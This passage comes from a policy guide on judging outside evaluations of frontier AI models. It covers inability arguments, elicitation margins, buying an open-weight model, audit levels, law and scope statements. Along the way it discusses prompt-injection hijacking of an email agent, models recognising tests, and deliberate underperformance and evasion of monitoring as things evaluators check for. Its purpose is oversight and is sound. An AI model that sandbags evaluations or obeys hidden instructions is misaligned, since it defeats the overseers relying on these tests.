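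Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the easiest ways to cause harm, such as helping someone with technical skills but no hacking experience to exploit a flaw in critical infrastructure. If a model cannot help even there, it is unlikely to be dangerous in attacks that demand more of it. This reasoning assumes that the harm requires the tested capability, which is false if attackers can reach the same goal by another route. They could do the difficult step themselves, or use a model of modest skill to run many simple attacks. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore adds the condition that the experts who list the routes be about as good at finding them as real users would be.

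No list can include kinds of attack that do not yet exist. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline in an emergency. Taking Kimi K3 offline is impossible because Moonshot AI has since released the model for others to run on their own computers, as TechInformed reports.

**T is easier than X.** Kimi K3 did not take full control of the browser engine, V8, in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, but it completed an attack on a simulated network. An evaluator who assumed that full exploits on ExploitBench (T) were easier than network attacks (X) would have wrongly concluded that Kimi K3 could not complete the network attack. V8 is a very hard target. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these V8 flaws, while someone attacking a hospital may need only a stolen password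 or an outdated server.

A better choice for T is a step that X requires. A model that cannot find the other machines on a network cannot move to them on its own, whatever its other skills. Lee and Brumley arrange their 16 milestones so that each level makes the next possible. The test must also detect the step. Flaws in V8's compiler often make the program produce wrong results without crashing, and the benchmark's checks for crashes and memory errors can miss this. A model could therefore trigger such a flaw without getting credit.

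**The model fails T under full elicitation.** *Safety Cases* requires that the model still fail after further training on the test tasks. For skilled attackers, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until further work brings little gain, and then to have an independent reviewer check the records. They acknowledge that a government might still do better, because it may have secret collections of software flaws to train a model on. The Kimi K3 assessment was preliminary and was not designed to meet this standard, and anyone can now adapt the model in ways the evaluators did not try.

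Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to leave room for such improvements. CAISI's scale can be used to estimate roughly how much room is needed. In UK AISI's earlier example, a larger computing budget raised a model's score from 5 to 30 percent, which multiplies the odds of success by about eight and equals a gain of about 360 points. If Kimi K3's true success rate were 7 percent, the upper bound, and better elicitation added 400 points, the rate would rise to about 43 percent on equally difficult tasks. So 0 of 41 is weak evidence that nobody could get the model to build such exploits.

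### When the argument still works as models improve

The argument applies to one model for a limited time. *Safety Cases* states as a premise that the model must remain incapable throughout its deployment, even as it learns or people modify it. A claim about AI models in general becomes outdated faster. In May 2026, Lee and Brumley reported that none of the eight publicly available models they tested had achieved arbitrary code execution in the main set-up. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public, had done so on 18 of the 41 flaws. By July, the leading models in NIST's assessment averaged 20.

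CAISI's scores give a rough idea of how long a safety margin lasts. GPT-5, from August 2025, performed about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 800 points. GPT-5.5, released about eight months after GPT-5, scored 1,260. At that pace, about 58 points a month, a 400-point margin would last about seven months. These are overall scores, so the capability to cause a particular harm could grow faster or slower.

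The inference that a model cannot do an untested task is strongest when the model fails, by a wide margin, an easy step that the task requires. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, triggered only a handful of the 41 flaws and never got further than triggering them, with or without reminders. This is good evidence that it could not build a full exploit for them with similar tools, although the researchers did not train it further. The inference is also safer for a closed model, because the developer can withdraw the model and an evaluator can repeat the test after every update.

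Developers of the most capable models can no longer credibly claim that their models are unable to cause some harms. A model that completes The Last Ones in six or seven of ten attempts can clearly attack a small, weakly defended network. Its developer has to argue instead that safeguards prevent the model from using this capability, or that the model would reliably refrain from using it. The first claim needs safeguard tests and the second needs tendency tests, because further capability tests cannot support either.

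The developer can still argue that its model is unable to attack a harder target, such as a large hospital with its own security team. This requires a new test that is easier than attacking such a hospital but that the model still fails. The Last Ones cannot be that test, because the leading models pass it. The evaluator could add one basic defence to the network, such as software that disconnects a machine when it detects an intruder. If the model failed under full elicitation, the official could provisionally conclude that the model could not, on its own, attack a hospital with at least that defence. The conclusion would not apply to a clinic without it.

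## Deciding whether to rely on an outside evaluation

People usually need only one claim from an evaluation report, for one decision. The following questions help a reader decide whether that claim is good enough. They start with coverage because the other answers don't matter if nobody tested the right thing.

1. Did the evaluator test the capability that matters? If not, the reader needs another report or a new test.
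2. Were the test conditions at least as favourable as those the user or attacker will have? If not, a failure shows only that the model failed under weaker conditions.
3. Did the evaluator test the version that people will use? If not, someone has to find out what changed.
4. Did the evaluator publish the full result? If not, the reader should ask for the rest.
5. Can someone act on the result, for example by delaying a release, adding a safeguard or cancelling a contract? If not, even an excellent report changes nothing.

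The second question applies to findings that a model cannot do something. For a finding that a model does a job well, the test conditions should be no better than those its users will have. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because they had limited access to other versions. UK AISI has asked for more access, and its list, reposted in *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, includes a version that does not refuse requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and a way to train the model further.

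Partial publication can mislead even when every published sentence is true. Charnock and colleagues describe exit clauses that let a developer reduce the public report to a statement that a review took place. If evaluators complete ten assessments, three of them adverse, and developers use such clauses to withhold the findings of two adverse ones, the public sees one adverse result in eight instead of three in ten.

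The table applies the five questions to four decisions.

| Question | Developer's release | Public body's purchase of an open-weight model | Regulator's finding of compliance | Insurer's or court's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Harms in the company's safety framework, and any it omits | The buyer's own tasks; resistance to hijacking | Whatever the rule requires | The failure that could cause, or did cause, the loss |
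| Conditions | Safeguards off to show inability, on to show that they work | The buyer's tools and language; a skilled attacker | Those the rule specifies, if any | Those at the insured company, or where the harm occurred |
| Version | The final version | The copy that the supplier installs | Every version the rule covers | The version in use during the policy, or on the day of the harm |
| Full result | The developer usually has it | Public report, or a copy under the contract | The regulator should have it | An insurer can ask for it; a court may be able to order it |
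| Who can act | The developer | The buyer and its supplier | The regulator, if the law provides a penalty | The insurer through its price and terms; the court through its judgment |

### Buying an open-weight model

Suppose a health ministry wants an AI agent to read letters and emails sent to hospitals, summarise them and draft replies. A supplier offers to run GLM-5.2 on the ministry's own servers and cites CAISI's July 2026 assessment as evidence that the model is suitable.

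The hacking scores in that assessment matter less than they did when the official was worried about criminals, because criminals can download GLM-5.2 whether or not the ministry buys it. The ministry instead needs to know whether the agent will do the office work properly and whether someone could hijack it by hiding instructions in an email. If someone did hijack it, the hacking scores would become relevant, because the attacker would control a capable hacking tool inside the hospital's network.

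CAISI did not test office work, and it is unclear from its report whether anyone tested GLM-5.2 in other languages. The model's low score on Artificial Analysis' banking tasks is a reason for caution, but banking forms differ from hospital letters. The ministry therefore has no good evidence of how well the model does the main work it is paying for.

The evidence on hijacking is better. CAISI tried known public attacks with four malicious tasks and three routes and never hijacked the model. If those 12 combinations were a random sample of the hijackings the ministry might face, the true success rate could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/12)).

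Known attacks are also weaker than those a determined criminal could use. Because GLM-5.2's weights are public, an attacker can practise on a private copy until an attack works, without anyone noticing. CAISI's tailored attacks come closest to this threat. GLM-5.2 did worse on them than the American models and better than other open-weight models, but CAISI used only one malicious task and one route. Even a low success rate could be dangerous. If each tailored email had a 1 percent chance of working, an attacker who sent 100 would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

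The security company Gray Swan, which pays for its own public tests of hidden instructions, found open models generally more vulnerable than closed ones, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The most vulnerable, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, had a 94.3 percent chance of compromise across 15 attacks, compared with 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These results are another reason for care, but neither figure can be applied to GLM-5.2, so the ministry should ask Gray Swan whether it has tested that model.

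An open-weight model has the advantage that the ministry's copy stays the same until someone changes it, whereas a company can update a closed model overnight. But CAISI tested a compressed form of GLM-5.2, and the supplier may compress the model differently, train it further on hospital letters, or connect it to patient records. The supplier should state in writing which files it will install and how they differ from the ones CAISI used. If it offers the newer GLM-5.3 instead, the ministry has to start its assessment again.

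CAISI published enough detail for the ministry to see most of these gaps. But the centre has stopped publishing model assessments, so the ministry shouldn't plan on a public follow-up.

Z.ai cannot repair or withdraw a copy that runs on the ministry's servers, so only the ministry and its supplier can act. They can limit the agent to reading and drafting, require a staff member to approve each reply, and keep the agent away from patient records.

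The ministry would be sensible to run a trial before signing a full contract. Staff could have the model summarise 300 old letters in the ministry's own language and check every summary. If 5 percent of the summaries had serious errors, the standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points, precise enough to decide whether the agent saves work. Meanwhile, an outside security team could practise on a copy of the model and then attack the ministry's actual set-up. The contract should require the supplier to repeat both tests after any significant change and let the ministry cancel if the results get worse.

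Public buyers may already have the authority to demand more rigorous evaluation. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing law on procurement, performance measurement and evidence-based policymaking provides both the mandate and the means for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends audit requirements in public procurement, with especially strong ones for health and defence.

### Release, compliance, insurance and court cases

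A developer deciding whether to release a model usually has the full evaluation result and can act on it, but the result may not apply to the version it releases. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle in which testing leads to fixes and then to more testing. If the developer skips the last round of testing, the released model differs from the one the evaluator tested, and a fix for one problem may have caused another.

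A regulator asks whether the developer met a legal requirement, which is narrower than asking whether the model is safe. An accurate audit can still mislead the regulator if it omits important systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of an auditor who finds a company's flagship product well controlled but never sees a riskier internal tool with wider permissions. The company may also secure its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed to theft, and a thief could run the model without any safeguards. A regulator should compare the list of systems the auditor examined with the company's full list before accepting a finding of compliance.

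An insurer cares about losses at a particular customer, such as a hospital that has connected a model to its appointment system. Laboratory tests of the model alone give a poor idea of that risk. Kalkar and colleagues propose that in evaluations for insurance or procurement, each party should receive the findings relevant to its own system, without the other's confidential information. The hospital and its insurer could then learn how the model performs in the hospital's set-up without seeing the developer's trade secrets.

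For a court, the relevant version is the one in use on the day of the harm. The court may also want to know whether the developer had been warned. An adverse finding can help answer that even if the evaluator ran only a few tests under weak conditions, because it shows what the developer could have known. A favourable finding from the same tests would be much weaker evidence that the product was safe.

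### Do developers act on adverse findings?

Four researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center looked for public evidence of this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. The paper covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers narrowed down the reports' findings step by step.

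| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Findings that also met the study's significant-risk criteria | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings without a specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86%) |

To count as adverse, a finding had to be an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and indicate a possible safety hazard according to the developers' own public safety frameworks. A specific and proportionate response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding.

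Only 25 of the 179 findings passed that test. But a company counts as not having responded if it fixed a flaw without announcing the fix, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. Companies sometimes have good reason not to announce a fix, because a public description of a new filter can help people get around it. If companies quietly dealt with half of the other 154 findings, they would have responded to 102 of the 179, or 57 percent. Outsiders cannot see an attributable response to 86 percent of the findings, but the share that companies ignored could be far smaller.

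Using the developers' own frameworks makes the count harder for companies to dispute, but harms that the frameworks omit are unlikely to appear among the 211.

Governments don't fill the gap. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

Given the study's findings, the hospital official can't assume that a developer has fixed a problem because a warning about it was published. The official should ask the developer what it changed in response and who checked the change. Kalkar and colleagues would make this routine by having the company document its corrections and the evaluator retest them and look for new problems they had caused. The Belfer Center similarly recommends formal procedures for response and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs and transport.

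### Assurance levels

Two reports can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make that difference visible.

| Level | Duration and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
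| 2, moderate | Months; internal documents, staff interviews, all safeguards removable | Negligence; favourable results picked out of many | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; all models and relevant decisions | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
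| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception | Evasion methods that nobody yet knows | Several million dollars a year |

The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain. It predicted that the second level would become practical by mid-2026, and that the third and fourth might become practical during 2027 if companies and others invested heavily. It recommends the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

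An auditor doing a first-level audit might report finding no evidence in three weeks that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The official could not conclude from this that the model is unable to give such help, because such an audit can miss the capabilities that skilled attackers are best at drawing out.

A level also doesn't show which capabilities the auditor tested. A second-level audit might spend six months on biological weapons and not test hacking at all, so the official needs both the level and a list of the capabilities tested. The scheme should still help, because it requires auditors to state how much of their evidence relies on the company's own statements.

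### What the law requires

Legal rules rarely settle what an outside evaluator must test. They mostly regulate who evaluates, how often, and against whose standards.

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model. The article does not list capabilities that such an evaluation must cover. The Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, but does not require an outside evaluator. The voluntary code of practice, which names four risks, is the nearest thing to a minimum scope.

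Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement takes effect a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

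These audits check whether a developer follows its own stated protocols, according to the law firm Akerman, which was writing before the governor signed the bill. The law sets some subjects for those protocols, which LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists as catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's internal use of its models. But LegiScan's summary does not list any capabilities that the auditor must test. A developer could pass its audit even if its protocols never mention attacks that move through a hospital network, so the official should read the protocols before relying on the audit.

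California's SB 813, on independent verification organisations, became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under an earlier version of the bill, analysed by a California Assembly committee, a state agency would designate auditors with demonstrated expertise, who could check an AI system against state law or an "advanced safety standard". If the final law works the same way, the standard will set an audit's minimum scope, so readers will have to find out which one the auditor used. For example, a certificate based on a child safety standard would provide no evidence about hacking.

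In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. They also promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. NPR's account mentions no minimum list of capabilities, and a company that broke the promise would face no legal penalty.

A regulator can therefore be right that a developer "complies" without answering the official's question. A law could help by naming the harms that every evaluation must address and requiring a reason for each omission. A fixed list would go out of date, as the EU code's list already has on groups of agents, so lawmakers would also need to let someone update it.

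### The debate over false reassurance

Developers see value in outside evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outsiders who repeat a company's tests often find errors in the original set-up, biased scoring, or a model that reacts strongly to small changes in the prompt. Reviewers can also catch bad reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that there is none. The Forum adds that outsiders may know things a company doesn't, especially in classified areas. UK AISI, for example, is part of the UK government and says it has built one of the world's largest evaluation teams.

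Outside evaluators have found problems. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave "answers that should have been prevented" after the American and British AI safety institutes tried to get around its safeguards in 2024, in their first joint test of a model. A METR staff member at Anthropic later found weaknesses in the company's monitoring that the company had missed.

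Critics doubt that outside evaluators are independent enough. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68 percent were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received money from the developers they helped to evaluate. Some evaluators also have personal ties to developers. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Excluding everyone with a connection could leave too few qualified evaluators.

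OpenAI's arrangement with four outside assessors, announced in November 2026, has renewed the criticism. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams and choose which employees they speak to. Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company, but OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine has its own conflict of interest, but the terms it describes come largely from the companies' and assessors' announcements. Under such terms, an honest assessor could still miss whatever the company chose not to show. Even wide access would not guarantee useful results, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*.

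The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* treats narrow scope as no less serious a concern than lack of independence. It warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most and end up protecting AI companies. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An employer could comply with the law and tell applicants that an auditor had checked the tool, which might make applicants trust it more than the audit justified.

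A forum post, *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, goes further, arguing that when experts warn of human extinction and disagree about almost everything else, companies should have to prove that their systems are safe. In its view, evaluations shift this burden to others, who have to find a danger before anyone stops the company. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, replies that imperfect evidence is far better than the common alternative of making policy without any. He adds that readers can interpret an evaluation only if they know what the evaluator did and which model version and tools the evaluator used.

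Much of this disagreement depends on what would happen without evaluations. Most governments currently let developers release models without proving them safe, so evaluations are more likely to add a reason for caution than to remove one. If governments would otherwise block a release until the developer proved it safe, a few weeks of testing could give them an excuse to be less strict.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure that test results apply outside the test setting, but he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals of their own. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that evaluation results remain among the industry's best evidence on safety. Transluce is one of OpenAI's four assessors, so he has an interest in evaluations being trusted. His view is still compatible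 with Mallen's doubts, because the best available evidence can be too weak for a particular decision.

False reassurance comes mainly from favourable findings. If an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill reports a serious problem, the report is more believable because the evaluator had a reason to keep quiet. If it reports finding no serious problem, the official should check who chose the tests and what the developer withheld. For an important decision, the official should also look for a second evaluator who worked under different terms.

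## Writing the scope statement

Readers can find out who chose the tests and what a developer withheld only if the evaluator tells them, and the scope statement is the place to do so. Twelve fields, which fit on one page, cover what a reader needs. The evaluator in the hospital example filled in none of them. The better wordings below show what it might have written if all 200 tasks involved breaking into websites.

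An evaluator should draft the scope statement before testing anything. NAAIMES recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write, review and approve their experiments and a draft report before they start setting up the model. If the draft already has a line for each planned domain, an evaluator that runs out of time has to either explain the empty line or deliberately delete it.

### What the evaluator tested

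| Field | Poor wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | "We assessed the model's cyber capabilities." | "Could this model help a criminal of modest skill break into a hospital's network, reach the patient records and lock them?" |
| Version, date and safeguards | "We tested the latest version." | "We tested checkpoint 4.2-b from 3 to 14 March, with its refusal training in place and all filters off." |
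| Access received | "The developer gave us generous access." | "We queried the model through an API for ten working days. The developer refused our request for reasoning traces, citing security." |
| Capabilities tested | "We ran a broad set of hacking tasks." | "We ran 200 tasks, once each. Every task required the model to break into a website." |

The question comes first because readers need it to judge everything else, including whether the filters should have been off. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, asks evaluators to say whether a test represents a typical user, an expert, a malicious user or a particular setting such as healthcare. It also asks them to say whether the user makes a request once or rephrases it hundreds of times, as someone trying to get around safeguards would.

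The version field should identify the checkpoint and, as NAAIMES adds, the company that ran the model for the evaluator. Providers of the same model may compress it differently or let it read less text at once, and either can change its capabilities.

Readers can see from the access field why some evidence is missing. If a report contains no reasoning traces, the evaluator may not have asked for them, or the developer may have refused. The official can respond to a refusal, for example by asking the developer for its reasons.

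Under capabilities tested, evaluators should describe what the model had to do, since a benchmark's name rarely makes this clear. They should also give the number of tasks, so that readers can judge how much a string of failures rules out. ISED also asks whether the questions are public, which languages they use and when they were written. The date matters because correct answers can change, and ISED gives the example of a question about who is prime minister of Canada.

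### What it left out and how hard it tried

| Field | Poor wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Considered but not tested | "No evaluation can be exhaustive." | "We planned 40 tasks on movement between machines and dropped them when the developer cut the test period from 15 days to ten." |
| Test conditions | "We used standard settings." | "Each attempt had 2.5 million tokens and a command line but no scanning tools. All instructions were in English." |
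| Elicitation effort | "We made every effort to draw out the model's best performance." | "Two engineers spent six days improving prompts on 50 separate tasks. Scores were still rising when they stopped. We did no further training." |
| Leaked questions and underperformance | "We saw no sign of cheating." | "Nobody has published these tasks. We read 60 failed attempts, and in four the model wrote that it might be in a test. We did not check for deliberate underperformance in any other way." |

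The official needs to know the reason for each omission to decide how to respond. This field cannot list omissions that nobody thought of, but the evaluator can name the reference list it used, such as the 14 capabilities in the EU code, so that readers know where to look for them.

Test conditions need units. CAISI, for example, sets some budgets in "weighted tokens". It counts tokens the model writes at full weight, unique tokens it reads at 23 percent, and all tokens it reads, repeats included, at 2 percent. An agent that writes 400,000 tokens and reads 18.5 million, of which 1 million are unique, uses 400,000 + 230,000 + 370,000 = 1 million weighted tokens, although it processes almost 19 million ordinary ones. An evaluator that reported only "1 million tokens" would make the budget look far smaller than it was.

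NAAIMES asks evaluators to record which elicitation settings they tried, which they discarded and why. The full record is too long for a scope statement, but a short version can state the number of working days spent, the methods and whether scores were still rising at the end. The last is probably the most useful, because if scores were still rising, a more patient attacker would do better.

A claim to have found no problem means little unless the evaluator describes how it searched for one. NAAIMES points out that a model may recognise that it is being tested without writing this down, so a search of its written reasoning can miss that recognition. To address leaked questions, the evaluator should say whether the tasks were public before the developer trained the model.

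### Independence, conclusions and expiry

| Field | Poor wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Funding and control of publication | "This was an independent evaluation." | "The developer paid us £90,000. It could point out factual errors but could not edit or block this report." |
| Redactions | No mark where text is missing | "[We removed two sentences here at the developer's request, for security. Our conclusions do not depend on them.]" |
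| What the results support | "We found no serious capability." | "The model failed all 200 attempts to break into a website. We do not know whether it can move between machines." |
| End of validity | "Results reflect the model at the time of testing." | "Do not rely on this statement after the developer trains the model further or connects it to web search." |

The funding field applies to government evaluators too. They take no fee from the developer, but a minister or another office may be able to stop a report, and readers should know who has that power.

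Evaluators should mark each redaction where the text is missing. In METR's Frontier Risk Report, readers cannot locate every removal. A general note that "some material has been removed" leaves readers unsure whether the missing text concerned the claim they care about. Evaluators should also state whether each removal affects the conclusions, because only they and the developer have seen the full version.

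The conclusion should name the largest gap and give a range for each important score. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 percent interval runs from 74 to 89 percent, so another model that scores 87 percent may be no better.

The last field should name changes that the official could notice or ask about. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding also does not automatically carry over to another workplace, country or group of users. Anyone can alter a copy of an open-weight model, so for these models the evaluator has to word the field so that the statement expires separately for each copy.

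### What existing standards ask for

The table compares the twelve fields with three documents. The NAAIMES guidance of July 2026 covers automatically scored tests, and the Canadian guidance covers evaluations of any kind. Kalkar and colleagues propose a "verification record" for independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. They present its contents as a minimum, so they would not necessarily object to a field marked "not listed".

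| Field | NAAIMES | Canadian guidance | Verification record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Purpose, with an exact definition of what is measured | Purpose and context of use | The system's purpose, with permitted and excluded uses |
| Version, date and safeguards | Version, provider and safeguards, with a reason for their setting | Version and settings | Version, components, connected systems and controls |
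| Access received | Not covered | Not covered | Not listed |
| Capabilities tested | What each benchmark measures | Measures, types of task, languages | Uses that the finding covers |
| Considered but not tested | Excluded aspects | Limitations in general | Excluded elements and how they limit the conclusion |
| Test conditions | Prompts, model settings, attempts, scoring | Prompts, settings, scoring | Operating environment, users, tools |
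| Elicitation effort | Settings tried and discarded, with reasons | Not covered separately | Not listed |
| Leaked questions and underperformance | Risk of leaks; signs that the model recognised the test | Whether questions are public, and their age | Not listed |
| Funding and control of publication | Not covered | Conflicts of interest | Not listed |
| Redactions | Not covered | What to withhold and what to publish in its place | Not listed |
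| What the results support | Margins of error; interpretation is out of scope | Margins of error; where results may not apply | Only the uses and conditions in the record |
| End of validity | Not covered | Not covered | New review after an update |

NAAIMES is the most thorough on how to run a test but deliberately leaves out interpretation. An evaluator could follow it fully and still publish "no serious capability found" without saying what that finding doesn't cover. Kalkar and colleagues are the strictest about omissions, because they want evaluators to explain how each exclusion affects the conclusion. None of the three addresses what access the evaluator received, although a developer can make some tests impossible by refusing access.

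Evaluators have to look elsewhere for rules on redaction. SecureBio, which follows the voluntary standard AEF-1, withholds protected intellectual property and material that could help someone cause harm. Developers may not redact its results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings, and SecureBio states whether each redaction materially affects its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues recommend almost the same rule for embedded assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships between auditors and the companies they audit.

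Much of this draws on two official texts. NAAIMES built its guidance on NIST AI 800-2, a set of practices for benchmark tests that CAISI had released as a draft for public comment by February 2026, according to NIST. It took three principles for test design from the draft: results should be comparable between models, conditions should resemble real use, and the cost should be under control. The EU's code of practice, as NAAIMES notes, requires evaluations to show internal validity (the score reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the score carries over to real use) and reproducibility (someone else can get the same result). A scope statement cannot prove any of these, but nobody could repeat a test without the version, conditions and elicitation fields. Evaluators of chemical and biological capabilities also have a specialised reporting standard, STREAM.

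Published results often fall short of such requirements. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who work on evaluating AI's wider effects, says that benchmark scores routinely appear without the prompts, the settings, the evaluator's identity or the limits within which they hold. This is a general judgement, not a compliance rate. The coalition treats an empty field as a claim the evaluator has not made rather than as an error, which is a good approach for readers to copy.

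### A sample statement for GLM-5.2

The statement below is based on CAISI's published assessment of GLM-5.2 and the coverage map made from it. "Not stated" marks information that the assessment does not contain.

> 1. Question: How capable and secure is GLM-5.2, and how well do its safeguards work, compared with leading American and Chinese models?
> 2. Version: CAISI tested the compressed (FP8) open weights with model-level safeguards on and no added filters. The report does not state the test dates.
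> 3. Access: CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers.
> 4. Tested: The tests covered hacking (326 tasks), software repair (489 tasks), school mathematics (143 tasks), software rewriting, science questions, resistance to hijacking, and refusal of cyber and biology requests. The report does not state the number of software rewriting tasks or science questions.
> 5. Not tested: The untested areas include the accuracy of biology answers, Z.ai's online service, versions with safeguards removed, movement between machines, manipulation, evading oversight, self-replication and automating AI research. The report does not state why they were left out.
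> 6. Conditions: CAISI allowed at most 300 messages per browser flaw and 1 million weighted tokens per hacking challenge. The report does not state the languages used or the number of attempts per task.
> 7. Elicitation: CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and mathematics prompt, and added automatic reminders in the browser test. The report does not mention any further training.
> 8. Checks: CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores with its set-up. One software benchmark is private. The report does not state whether CAISI checked for deliberate underperformance.
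> 9. Funding and publication: CAISI is part of the US government. The report does not state who approved publication.
> 10. Redactions: The report marks no redactions.
> 11. Conclusions: The results support comparisons with other models in hacking, software, science and mathematics under these conditions. They do not show that GLM-5.2 lacks any untested capability or that its biology answers are correct.
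> 12. End of validity: Any copy needs reassessment after further training, removal of safeguards, or a large increase in tools or computing budget. GLM-5.3 needs its own statement.

CAISI filled two of the twelve fields completely, eight in part, and left two open.

| Field | In the original | What is there and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Filled | Two stated aims |
| Version, date and safeguards | Partly filled | Exact version and safeguards; no test dates |
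| Access received | Filled | Where CAISI got the model and how it ran it |
| Capabilities tested | Partly filled | A description of every test; some task counts missing |
| Considered but not tested | Partly filled | A few omissions, without reasons |
| Test conditions | Partly filled | Budgets for the agent tests; no languages or attempts per task |
| Elicitation effort | Partly filled | Settings and prompts; no account of time spent or alternatives tried |
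| Leaked questions and underperformance | Partly filled | Which benchmarks are public; nothing on underperformance |
| Funding and control of publication | Partly filled | The agency's name; nothing on who could change or stop the report |
| Redactions | Left open | No statement either way |
| What the results support | Partly filled | Margins of error and some limits; no general statement about untested domains |
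| End of validity | Left open | The twelfth item in the sample is an addition |

CAISI could fill some of the blanks quickly. For instance, it must know when it ran the tests, which readers have to infer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and NIST published the assessment on 17 July, so unless CAISI had the model early, it ran the tests at some point in those 31 days. The cover date of 8 July does not narrow this down much, because the text gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it nine days later.

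Other blanks are harder to fill. An agency may not be free to describe who approves its reports. CAISI probably left out manipulation and self-replication because of its mandate, but only CAISI can confirm that, and it could do so in one sentence.

Where a caveat appears matters, as well as whether it appears. CAISI's executive summary warns on the second page, where a hurried reader will see it, that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards. The sentence explaining that the biology test did not measure accuracy is on page 18 of 21. Someone who reads only the summary will learn that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models and may well assume that its answers are correct.

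### Would a list of gaps help attackers?

Criminals could use a published list of untested capabilities to see where nobody has looked, which is a reasonable but usually small worry. The model may still have defences in those areas, and anyone with an account can try it on whatever they like. The hospital official, who cannot run the tests, gains more from the list than a criminal does.

The Canadian guidance lists three kinds of material to consider withholding: dangerous data sets, methods of getting past safeguards, and test questions that developers could train on. It does not include a list of domains among these. For a dangerous data set, ISED suggests describing how the evaluator built and checked it, perhaps with invented examples. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that detailed documentation can help people exploit a model's protections, but it is mainly concerned with details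 of how those protections work.

The worry is more serious when an entry is very specific. "We did not test the filters on requests in Yoruba" is close to an instruction for attackers, because in Gaikwad's small experiment a model gave unsafe answers in Yoruba but none in English. An evaluator could tell the developer first and publish the detail after a fixed period, as security researchers often do with software flaws. Until then, the public version could say that the evaluator tested the filters only in English, although a clever attacker would draw the same conclusion. A government may sometimes have to withhold even the name of a domain.

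### Would developers train to the test?

A developer that knows which benchmark an evaluator uses can train its model on the same questions, or on artificial questions that resemble them. The model's score then rises more than its ability. ISED concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large share of their questions to reduce this risk substantially, and says that evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

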